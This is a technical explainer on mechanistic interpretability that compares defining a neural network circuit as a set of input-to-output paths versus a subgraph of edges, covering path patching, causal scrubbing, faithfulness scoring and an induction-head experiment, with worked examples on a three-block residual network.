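# Defining a neural network circuit as a set of paths or as a subgraph of edges

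## Background: components, connections and routes in a residual network

A circuit is the part of a trained neural network that produces a given behaviour. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, and researchers mostly apply it to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. For example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers describe a circuit by listing either the important connections between components or complete routes from the input to the output. Both descriptions make sense because a transformer adds up the results of its components.

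### The residual stream

A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

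Each head or MLP takes the current vector as input, computes an update of the same length, and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. Researchers therefore describe components as "reading from" the stream and "writing to" it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum by a final matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

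In symbols, if $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, substitute each layer's equation into the next and arrive at

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big).$$

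The final residual stream is the sum of the embedding and every layer's updates. Each attention update is itself a sum, with one term per head. Attention is usually described as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products.

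These equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each attention layer and each MLP. The size of the rescaling depends on the whole sum, so we cannot trace one addend through it independently of the others. This does not affect the graph if we treat the rescaling as the first step inside the component, because the component's input is then still a plain sum.

### From a running sum to a graph

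A computational graph is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are model components, and each edge is a direct connection from one component's output to a later component's input.

The residual stream determines where the edges go. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) state the rule in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*: wherever the model computes $f(a+b)$, there is one edge from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$. The input of any component is the embedding plus all earlier updates, so every earlier component has a direct edge to every later one, however many layers lie between them. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they have no edges between them, but that layer's MLP comes after them and receives an edge from each. The graph also has an embedding node, with edges to every other node, and an output node, with edges from every other node.

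Most of these edges have no counterpart in the software, which keeps a single running sum and never computes a separate connection from, say, layer 2 to layer 9. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers draw such edges anyway because the stream is additive. The edges are still real in that each can be changed separately. Anyone who has stored the update from a layer 2 head can subtract it from the input of a layer 9 head, put another vector in its place, and leave the inputs of all other components alone. Elhage and colleagues show the same connection in the weights by multiplying the earlier layer's write matrix by the later layer's read matrix. The product describes how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer picks up.

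An attention head uses the stream in three separate ways. It computes a *query* at the position it is updating, and a *key* and a *value* at that position and each earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by its output matrix. The query and keys therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, while the values determine what information it moves.

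Three different matrices produce a head's query, key and value, so an earlier component can strongly affect one of them and barely affect the others. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that one group of heads changes the queries of another group, which turns the second group's attention away from the name that occurs twice in the prompt. A single edge between two heads cannot show that the influence runs through the query. Many graphs therefore give each head three inputs and draw three edges into it from every earlier component.

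Giving each attention head separate query, key and value inputs, instead of a single input, nearly triples the number of edges in the graph for GPT-2 small. With layers numbered from 0, a head in layer $\ell$ has $1 + 13\ell$ components before it: the embedding, plus twelve heads and one MLP for each earlier layer. The twelve heads in that layer, with three inputs each, therefore receive $36(1+13\ell)$ edges, which sums to 31,320 over all twelve layers. The MLPs add 1,014 edges and the output node adds 157, for a total of 32,491, the same number that *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives for this model. With one input per head, the total would be 11,611.

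The researcher chooses how finely to divide the model. A node can be a whole head, a single neuron, or a head at one token position, as in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, stress that one can split or merge nodes without changing the function the graph computes. A circuit is therefore defined relative to a particular graph, and two circuits drawn on different graphs are not directly comparable.

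### A network with three blocks

A residual network with three blocks has the features that matter and is small enough to write out in full, whereas a graph with 32,491 edges is too large to work through by hand. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) used a three-block network in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* to analyse image-recognition networks, which also add each block's output to a running sum.

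Call the input $x$, the blocks $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the output $y$. Each block has one input, and there are no token positions to keep track of. Writing $a_i$ for the output of block $f_i$,

$$a_0 = f_0(x), \quad a_1 = f_1(x + a_0), \quad a_2 = f_2(x + a_0 + a_1), \quad y = x + a_0 + a_1 + a_2.$$

The graph has five nodes, and each has an edge to every node after it. Four edges leave $x$ (to $f_0$, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $y$), three leave $f_0$, two leave $f_1$ and one leaves $f_2$, for a total of ten.

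A path is an unbroken chain of edges from the model's input to its output. To find the paths, substitute the equations into one another until only $x$ remains, and number each occurrence of $x$:

$$y = x_1 + f_0(x_2) + f_1\big(x_3 + f_0(x_4)\big) + f_2\Big(x_5 + f_0(x_6) + f_1\big(x_7 + f_0(x_8)\big)\Big).$$

All eight are the same input. The numbers only mark the places where it enters, and each place is the start of exactly one path:

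| Path | Copy of the input | Route |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | $x_1$ | $x \to y$ |
| $p_2$ | $x_2$ | $x \to f_0 \to y$ |
| $p_3$ | $x_3$ | $x \to f_1 \to y$ |
| $p_4$ | $x_4$ | $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$ |
| $p_5$ | $x_5$ | $x \to f_2 \to y$ |
| $p_6$ | $x_6$ | $x \to f_0 \to f_2 \to y$ |
| $p_7$ | $x_7$ | $x \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$ |
| $p_8$ | $x_8$ | $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$ |

Veit and colleagues note that a path either enters or skips each block, so three blocks give $2^3 = 8$ paths. Each further block doubles the count, so a real transformer has far too many paths to list. The written-out formula is itself a graph, in which $f_0$ appears four times and $f_1$ twice. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call it the treeified graph.

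A path is a route through the network, and in general it does not correspond to a separate term in a sum. Block $f_2$ receives the sum of the signals from four routes, and unless $f_2$ is linear, its output does not split into separate contributions from $p_5$, $p_6$ and so on. Elhage and colleagues do obtain one term per path, but for transformers without MLPs and with the attention weights held fixed.

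### Patching

To test whether a part of the network matters, researchers replace the values it passes on and see how the output changes. This is called patching, and it needs two inputs. The *reference input* is the one on which researchers want to explain the network's behaviour. The *counterfactual input* is an altered version of it, and the values the network computes on this version replace those outside the proposed circuit. For the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues made the altered version by putting three unrelated names into the same sentence pattern, which keeps the grammar but leaves no single plausible answer.

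Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they tried the simpler method of setting the values to zero. They argue that zero is arbitrary and that later components may depend on an earlier one's average output, so they replaced activations with averages over the altered sentences. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from an actual run on another input because more interpretability projects have used them. They also cite a 2022 argument for such values by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who say that zeros and averages both take the model too far from the states it can actually reach.

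Write $x_r$ for the reference input and $x_c$ for the counterfactual one. The bluntest intervention patches a whole component. If $f_0$ is the target, then $f_1$, $f_2$ and $y$ all receive $f_0(x_c)$ in place of $f_0(x_r)$. *Edge patching* replaces only the value that chosen edges carry. Patching the edge $f_0 \to f_2$ gives

$$y = x_r + a_0 + a_1 + f_2\big(x_r + f_0(x_c) + a_1\big),$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ keep their reference values. Only $f_2$ receives the altered output of $f_0$. *Path patching* feeds the counterfactual input down chosen paths and leaves all other paths on the reference input. In the written-out formula, that means setting some of the eight numbered copies to $x_c$ and the rest to $x_r$.

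Papers use these names inconsistently. Wang and colleagues introduced "path patching" for an intervention on the direct routes from one attention head to a chosen set of later components, where a route may pass through MLPs but not through other heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths from input to output. A survey by Barez and colleagues uses the same name for replacing the value on a single edge. That operation is edge patching, which is different because one edge usually lies on several paths. For instance, the edge $f_0 \to f_1$ belongs to both $p_4$ and $p_8$.

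### Two lists for one circuit

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for such subgraphs with an algorithm that removes edges one at a time. As of 2026, this is still the usual definition in automated circuit discovery. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, take a subset of the nodes and a subset of the edges, and call the circuit faithful if the model's behaviour on a dataset is preserved when everything else is removed. Wu and Barez observe that the edges alone are enough to specify a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), which proves guarantees about circuits in image classifiers, also starts from a subgraph, as do Chen and colleagues and the survey by Barez and colleagues.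 These papers differ over what values the removed edges should carry. Chen and colleagues, for example, set them to zero by default.

A circuit defined as a set of kept edges is an *edge subgraph*. It includes every path that uses only kept edges, even paths that nobody intended to include.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues start from paths. They hypothesize that certain paths carry the effect of the input on the output over a given set of inputs, and that all other paths are unimportant. A circuit defined as a list of individually chosen input-to-output paths is a *path set*. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call paths strictly more expressive than sets of nodes, and their small example shows why. Suppose that $f_0$ and $f_1$ both matter, but $f_1$ does not use the output of $f_0$. A list of nodes has to include both blocks and cannot show that the second does not use the first. A list of paths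 can show this, but so can a list of edges that omits $f_0 \to f_1$. The advantage over nodes therefore does not settle whether paths are also more expressive than edges.

The three-block network has ten edges and eight paths, which allow 1,024 different edge lists but only 256 path lists, so the two cannot match one to one. Some edge lists must be redundant. For example, the empty list and the list with only $x \to f_0$ both contain no complete path. Converting paths to edges is harder. Suppose a researcher believes that exactly two paths matter, $p_4$ ($x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$) and $p_7$ ($x \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$). Together they use six of the ten edges. Is choosing those six edges equivalent to choosing the two paths?

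## How a set of paths is specified and tested

We have to run both choices on the model and compare the outputs to find out whether they are equivalent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed a way to run a set of paths on any network that can be drawn as a computational graph. Their method gives each path its own copy of the input, so a researcher can change the input to one path without changing the input to the others.

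### The four parts of a hypothesis

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write a hypothesis as a tuple $H = (\mathcal{G}, \delta, P, D)$:

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the computational graph.
- $\delta$ measures how different two outputs are. It can be the absolute difference between two numbers, or the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
- $P$ is the set of paths that the researcher considers important.
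- $D$ is a distribution over pairs $(x_r, x_c)$ of a reference input and a counterfactual input.

The claim is that, for pairs from $D$, the output stays the same when every path outside $P$ receives $x_c$ instead of $x_r$. This specifies where the computation happens but not what is computed. It applies only to the inputs in $D$, because a path that has no effect on one dataset may matter on another.

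Researchers can draw $x_c$ at random from the same dataset, edit $x_r$, average the inputs, or set the input to zero, and this choice affects what they find. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared two options on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where GPT-2 tends to continue with a number larger than N. GPT-2 small completes these prompts with some number 88.1% of the time. When all its attention heads received a version of the prompt with random noise added, the figure fell to 26.9%. When they received the same prompt with a different number, it stayed at 88.1%. To find the heads that use the value of N, researchers need to substitute a different number, because noise also hides the presence of a number and so would pick out heads that merely detect one.

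### Giving every path its own input

The paths in an ordinary computational graph share components, so we cannot change the input to one of them in isolation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two blocks:

$$G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x), \qquad A(x) = f_0(x) + x.$$

In the earlier case, both blocks matter but $f_1$ does not use the output of $f_0$. This can happen in a transformer when $f_0$ writes to one part of the residual stream and $f_1$ reads from another. The hypothesis is that the path $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$ is unimportant and the other three paths are important. Replacing the output of $f_0$ everywhere would be the wrong test, because it would also change the important path $x \to f_0 \to y$.

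The solution is to build the treeified graph. Find a node whose output goes to more than one place, and copy it together with everything upstream of it, so that each consumer has its own copy. Here $A$ feeds both $f_1$ and the output, so it needs two copies. Each copy of $A$ uses $x$ twice, once directly and once through $f_0$, so $x$ needs four. The order of copying does not matter, and the formula becomes

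$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

If all four copies hold the same value, $G_T$ gives the same output as $G$. To test a hypothesis, set each copy according to its path $p_i$:

$$x_i = \begin{cases} x_r & \text{if } p_i \in P, \\ x_c & \text{if } p_i \notin P. \end{cases}$$

Call the result $G_H(x_r, x_c)$. In the example only $x_3$ belongs to an unimportant path, so

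$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = f_1\big(f_0(x_c) + x_r\big) + f_0(x_r) + x_r.$$

Block $f_0$ now runs twice. Its result on $x_c$ goes to $f_1$, and its result on $x_r$ goes to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Judea Pearl had already defined the same quantity for causal models, as the path-specific effect.

The three-block network works the same way. If $P$ contains only $p_4$ ($x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$) and $p_7$ ($x \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$), then the fourth and seventh copies of the input get $x_r$ and the other six get $x_c$:

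$$y = x_c + f_0(x_c) + f_1\big(x_c + f_0(x_r)\big) + f_2\Big(x_c + f_0(x_c) + f_1\big(x_r + f_0(x_c)\big)\Big).$$

Block $f_1$ runs once on $x_c + f_0(x_r)$ and once on $x_r + f_0(x_c)$. It generally receives neither sum when the whole model runs on $x_r$ or $x_c$ alone. A large change in the output can therefore come from the unusual mixture of inputs or from a poor choice of paths.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, applied this to a real model. They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. The counterfactual sentence replaces the last two digits of the first year with 01. At one point they wanted to know how much the attention layer in layer 10 matters through its effect on MLP 10. The output of MLP 10 reaches the logits directly and through MLP 11,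 so they patched two routes together:

- attention 10 → MLP 10 → logits
- attention 10 → MLP 10 → MLP 11 → logits

MLP 10 then has two versions. One combines the counterfactual output of attention 10 with normal values for everything else, and goes to MLP 11 and the logits. The normal version goes to the attention heads in layer 11. Both routes start at attention 10 instead of at the model's input, so each represents all the complete paths that end with that route.

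When several paths are unimportant, they all receive the same $x_c$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered giving each path a different input but listed several reasons against it. One is that splitting a component into parts that add up to the original should not change the result. If the component is unimportant and all its parts receive the same $x_c$, they still add up to a value the component could produce, but with different inputs they may not. Similarly, if three blocks all compute the same function $f$ and a later block averages their outputs, a shared input gives $f(x_c)$, whereas three different inputs may give an average unlike anything the later block normally receives. A shared input also lets the software compute a repeated term only once.

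The shared input also allows two strong paths to count as unimportant if they cancel. Suppose that $f_0(x) \approx -x$ and the output is $x + f_0(x)$. Changing the input to either path alone changes the output, but changing both to the same $x_c$ leaves it near zero. So whether we can leave out a path can depend on which other paths we leave out with it.

### Scoring a hypothesis

A perfect hypothesis would leave the output unchanged for every pair in $D$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this too strict for modern networks, because it forces the researcher to include almost everything or to study very few inputs. They use the average unexplained effect instead:

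$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big].$$

To put this on a scale, they divide it by the average total effect, which is the change in output when every path receives the counterfactual input:

$$\mathrm{ATE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\big], \qquad \text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathrm{ATE}(H)}.$$

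For example, take the two-block network with $f_0(x) = 2x$, $f_1(z) = z^2$, $x_r = 1$ and $x_c = 0$. The full model outputs $3^2 + 3 = 12$ on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual one. If we treat $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$ as unimportant, the output is $(0 + 1)^2 + 2 + 1 = 4$. This leaves 8 of the total effect of 12 unexplained, so the hypothesis explains 33% of the effect.

A list with every path scores 100% and an empty list scores 0%, but a list can score below zero if it keeps only one of two paths that nearly cancel. For example, with the same two inputs and the output $x + f_0(x)$, where $f_0(x) = -0.9x$, the full model's output is 0.1. If we keep only the direct path, the output becomes 1, so the error is nine times the total effect and the proportion explained is −800%.

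The average can hide large errors on a few inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the maximum error instead where rare failures matter.

For language models, the graph can include the correct next token and the loss (a penalty for giving that token a low probability), with $\delta$ as the absolute difference in loss. The hypothesis then doesn't need to explain paths that only shift probability among wrong answers. However, if the model is usually right and confident, a completely different input produces a very large loss, and almost any hypothesis, even a poor one, looks good by comparison. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing by the loss of a uniform guess in such cases.

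It also matters whether we take the difference in loss before or after averaging. Averaging first gives

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[L(G_H(x_r, x_c), y_r)] - \mathbb{E}[L(G(x_r), y_r)]\,\big|,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y_r$ is the correct answer for $x_r$. This can be useful. Suppose that a dataset asks which of two animals is bigger, and also which is smaller. A part of the model that simply favours common words helps on one question and hurts on the other, so its effect cancels and it drops out of the explanation, which is what someone studying animal facts would want.

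The same cancellation can hide a false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a study of a closely related test, gives an example with a model that should add up a list of numbers but always returns the sum plus 2. The last number is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose someone wrongly claims that the last number has no effect, and we test this by replacing it at random. The original error is always 2. After the replacement, the error is 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest, so the average is still 2 and the false claim gets a perfect score. If we instead take the absolute difference between the two errors for each input before averaging, the difference is 2 in half the cases and 0 in the other half. The average unexplained effect is then 1, which shows that the claim is false. According to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the score that Wang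 and colleagues used to compare their circuit with the full model is also a difference of averages, so it has the same weakness.

### The induction experiment

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test an existing explanation of induction, a simple form of copying in which the model predicts [B] after [A][B]…[A]. For example, GPT-2 assigns a much higher probability to "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" than after "N" alone.

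Elhage and colleagues had explained this with two attention heads. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of [B], $j$, attends to the previous position and records at $j$ that the token there is [A]. In a later layer, an induction head at the position of the second [A], $i$, uses that record to attend to $j$ and copies [B] to the output. The experiment measured how much of the induction heads' effect this minimal explanation accounts for.

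The model was a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. It supplied information about token positions to the queries and keys but not to the values, so this information never entered the residual stream. From the attention patterns, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues identified head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. The data were the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Feeding another randomly chosen text to all paths through the two induction heads produced an average absolute change in loss of 0.702 per token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues defined this change as 0%, so the scores below are shares of the effect of these two heads, not of the whole model's behaviour.

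The minimal account makes a separate claim about each of the three inputs to an induction head:

- **Direct-V:** the value depends only on the token at $j$, which arrives directly from the embedding.
- **Direct-Q:** the query depends only on the token at $i$, which also arrives directly.
- **PTH-K:** the key depends only on the output of the previous-token head. At this stage that head may use the current token or any earlier one.

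Direct-V explains 64.1% of the effect, Direct-Q 48.7% and PTH-K 53.3%. Together they explain only 28.2%. The combined score is lower because the combined test restricts all three inputs, while each separate test restricts only one. The combined list is also very short, with 15 paths in one example prompt.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths in three stages. Several layer 0 heads attend partly to their own position, so that part of their output is a transformed copy of the token there. The induction heads could have learned to read these copies in addition to the original. The first stage therefore added the paths from token $i$ through each of the eight layer 0 heads to the query, and the corresponding eight from token $j$ to the value. For the key, it added paths from token $j-1$ through the layer 0 heads, but removed paths from earlier tokens. The score rose to 86.2% for the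 value hypothesis and 72.6% for the query hypothesis, but reached only 55.8% for the key hypothesis. The combined score rose to 48.6%.

The small gain for the key suggested that earlier tokens matter after all. Head 0.6, for example, attends to several recent tokens, which would let the model match a longer pattern such as [A1][A2][B]…[A1][A2]. The second stage added paths to the key from tokens as far back as $j-3$ and to the query from tokens as far back as $i-2$. This raised the combined score to 55.2%. The shortest window that worked well was three tokens.

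To find what was still missing, they compared the loss on each token in individual texts before and after patching. Patching tended to raise the loss on words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. They proposed that head 1.5 also does something simpler than induction, which they called parroting, where it attends to earlier tokens that are likely to appear again, whether or not the preceding tokens match. For this, the head's key must contain information about the token at $j$ itself. The third stage added the paths that carry this information, directly and through layer 0, and the combined score rose to 73.5%.

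| Stage | Main addition | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal account | – | 28.2% |
| First | Copies of the same tokens written by layer 0 heads | 48.6% |
| Second | Matches on up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Third | The token at $j$ in the key of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

Adding paths usually improves the score, and a list of all paths would reach 100%, so the rise alone does not show that the parroting explanation is right. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found separate evidence for it by testing the second-stage hypothesis on tokens where induction helps and on tokens that repeat an earlier, uncommon word for any reason. Based on the errors they report, the hypothesis explains about 76% on the first group and 46% on the second, as we would expect if it covered induction but missed parroting. Even the final list leaves about a quarter of the two heads' effect unexplained.

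### Sufficient but incomplete

The average unexplained effect shows whether a set of paths is sufficient to reproduce the output, but not whether the set is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a model that decides by majority vote among identical components. If there are five, any three determine the result, so a hypothesis with three of them scores as well as one with all five. They would prefer the smaller hypothesis by default, although it leaves out two components that do the same job. They expect something similar in real networks when many related signals feed into a function that levels off, because most of the signals are enough to push it to its limit.

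A second test reverses the inputs, so that the proposed circuit receives the counterfactual input and everything else receives the reference input. Hanna and colleagues ran both tests, scoring the model by the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid years. The full model scored 81.7%. It scored 72.7% when only their circuit received the reference input and −36.6% when the inputs were reversed, so the rest of the model could not do the task alone.

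However, the reverse test does not solve the majority-vote problem. If three of five voters receive a counterfactual input that changes their vote, the result changes too, so a hypothesis that includes only those three voters passes both tests even though it omits the other two.

GPT-2 small has a related kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three heads that contribute most to naming the right person in their task, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Most of these backup heads do little while the main heads work. A list of paths that omits them could therefore score well but be a poor guide to the effect of removing the main heads.

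### The relation to causal scrubbing

Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced in 2022. In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis includes a second, simpler graph that describes what parts of the model compute. For example, if a model takes three numbers, the hypothesis might be that component A checks whether the first is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D checks whether either condition holds. Under this hypothesis, the third number is irrelevant.

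Causal scrubbing then replaces anything supposedly irrelevant with values from random other inputs, as path patching does. It also replaces important values with values from inputs that should be equivalent. For example, if A only checks whether the first number is greater than 3, its outputs for 5 and 8 should be interchangeable.

Path patching leaves out the second kind of replacement, because every important path keeps the exact reference input. It can therefore show that D depends on A, but not that A represents "greater than 3". But it is simpler to run and needs only two inputs at a time, while causal scrubbing generally needs more.

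Redwood had already applied causal scrubbing to induction in a two-layer model of the same design, with the same three heads in the same roles. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that the minimal account recovered 90% of the effect for the value, 51% for the query, 79% for the key and 35% for all three together. Later refinements raised the combined figure to 86%. These percentages are higher than those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, but unlike them, Redwood compared average losses, which allows errors to cancel, and included only tokens after which induction tends to be useful.

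Percentages from studies with different metrics or datasets are not comparable, even when the hypotheses look alike. For the key, Redwood's hypothesis allowed the previous-token head to use only the token immediately before. It still scored 79%, while a looser version scored 53.3% in the later study.

### Three meanings of "path patching"

The original procedure of Wang and colleagues measures how one attention head, the sender, affects a later component, the receiver. It runs the model four times:

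1. Run the model on the reference input and store the activations.
2. Do the same for the counterfactual input.
3. Run it on the reference input again, but give the sender its counterfactual output and hold every other head at its reference output. Let the MLPs recompute, and record what reaches the receiver.
4. Run it on the reference input once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

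Because the MLPs recompute in the third run, routes through them count as direct. Wang and colleagues were studying attention heads and chose not to intervene on the MLPs. They found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any one of the MLPs after the first layer, but failed when they removed all of them. A "direct" effect between two heads may therefore include computation by the MLPs between them.

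*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, presents Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' version as a generalisation of Wang and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues tend to send the counterfactual down a path they suspect is important and look for a large change, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tend to send it down all the paths they believe are unimportant and hope for no change.

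In the third, looser use, the "path" is a single connection between two components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide, describes path patching as a patch that affects only one target component. Barez and colleagues also use "path patching" for a single edge and cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, although that paper defines it for whole paths. Elsewhere in their survey, Barez and colleagues write "paths or edges" as if the two were interchangeable.

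Versions of path patching with one sender and one receiver differ in which components they freeze, meaning hold at their reference values. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of interpretability methods, defines path patching in these terms and notes that the simplest experiments freeze nothing. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one such experiment and warns that the results do not establish direct communication between two heads.

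| Components frozen between sender and receiver | Routes that carry the change |
|---|---|
| All of them | Only the direct edge |
| Attention heads but not MLPs | The direct edge and routes through MLPs |
| None | Every route |

In the three-block network, let $f_0$ be the sender and $f_2$ the receiver. If we freeze $f_1$, the change travels only along $p_6$ ($x \to f_0 \to f_2 \to y$). Otherwise, it also travels along $p_8$ ($x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$). Under the convention of Wang and colleagues, whether we freeze $f_1$ depends on whether it is an attention head or an MLP.

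None of these sender-and-receiver versions is designed to isolate a single complete path. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition to locate circuits in language models, observes that existing path and edge patching techniques usually change a set of paths that share certain edges. To change $p_4$ without $p_8$, which shares the edge $f_0 \to f_1$, we have to send the altered output of $f_1$ to $y$ and its original output to $f_2$:

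$$y = x_r + f_0(x_r) + f_1\big(x_r + f_0(x_c)\big) + f_2\Big(x_r + f_0(x_r) + f_1\big(x_r + f_0(x_r)\big)\Big).$$

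## How an edge subgraph is run and when it equals a path set

To run an edge subgraph, we run the model on the counterfactual input, then run it on the reference input while overwriting the values on every edge outside the subgraph with those from the first run. This does not require writing out a formula or copying any component. It gives the same output as path patching with every path inside the subgraph marked as important. However, some path sets do not correspond to any edge subgraph.

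### Running a set of kept edges

Conmy and colleagues first run the unmodified model on the counterfactual input and store all its activations. They then run it on the reference input, but give each edge outside the subgraph its stored value. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to a component $v$ in this second run as

$$\mathrm{input}_v = \sum_{u \to v} \Big( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \Big).$$

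The sum covers every component $u$ with an edge to $v$. The number $i_{uv}$ is 1 if we keep the edge and 0 if we drop it. The term $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current, patched run, and $z'_u$ is its stored output from the counterfactual run. The model behaves as it does on the reference input if we keep every edge, and as it does on the counterfactual input if we drop every edge.

Hanna and colleagues warn that $z_u$ is not the output of $u$ on an unmodified reference run, because some of the inputs to $u$ may already be counterfactual. The six edges used by $p_4$ ($x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$) and $p_7$ ($x \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$) provide an example. Here $c_i$ is the stored counterfactual output of block $f_i$, and $m_i$ is its output in the patched run.

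| Node | Kept edges from | Dropped edges from | Value in the patched run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_0$ | $x$ | – | $m_0 = f_0(x_r)$ |
| $f_1$ | $x$, $f_0$ | – | $m_1 = f_1(x_r + m_0)$ |
| $f_2$ | $f_1$ | $x$, $f_0$ | $m_2 = f_2(x_c + c_0 + m_1)$ |
| $y$ | $f_1$, $f_2$ | $x$, $f_0$ | $x_c + c_0 + m_1 + m_2$ |

Block $f_2$ receives a mixture, so $m_2$ generally differs from its output on either input alone. The kept edge $f_2 \to y$ carries this mixed result. Written out, the output is

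$$y = x_c + f_0(x_c) + f_1\big(x_r + f_0(x_r)\big) + f_2\Big(x_c + f_0(x_c) + f_1\big(x_r + f_0(x_r)\big)\Big).$$

When we ran $p_4$ and $p_7$ as a path set, $f_1$ received $x_c + f_0(x_r)$ in one place and $x_r + f_0(x_c)$ in the other. In the edge run, it receives $x_r + f_0(x_r)$ in both. Choosing the six edges is not equivalent to choosing the two paths, because the six edges also contain $p_3$ ($x \to f_1 \to y$) and $p_8$ ($x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$), and the edge run includes them.

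A list of whole components would include even more paths. The two paths use all three blocks, so a test that replaces only the outputs of unlisted blocks would have nothing to replace, and all eight paths would stay on the reference input. This matters for published results because, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by replacing whole components.

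Miller and colleagues also compare inserting counterfactual values outside the circuit with running the model on the counterfactual input and inserting stored reference values inside the circuit. The two tests differ because the second lets the reference signal travel along edges outside the circuit. Suppose the circuit contains only the three edges of $p_4$. Once $f_0$ receives $x_r$, it outputs $f_0(x_r)$, which also reaches $f_2$ and $y$. The stored value on $f_1 \to y$ is $f_1(x_r + f_0(x_r))$, which includes the effect of $x_r$ through the excluded edge $x \to f_1$. The reference input therefore affects the output along $p_2$, $p_3$, $p_6$ and $p_8$ as well as $p_4$.

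### Why each component needs only two values

In path patching, different copies of a component may receive different inputs. An edge subgraph avoids most of the work of running these copies separately. Joseph Miller explained in a blog post that edge patching gives the same result as the treeified version if the hypothesis specifies only which edges are important and uses one reference input and one counterfactual input.

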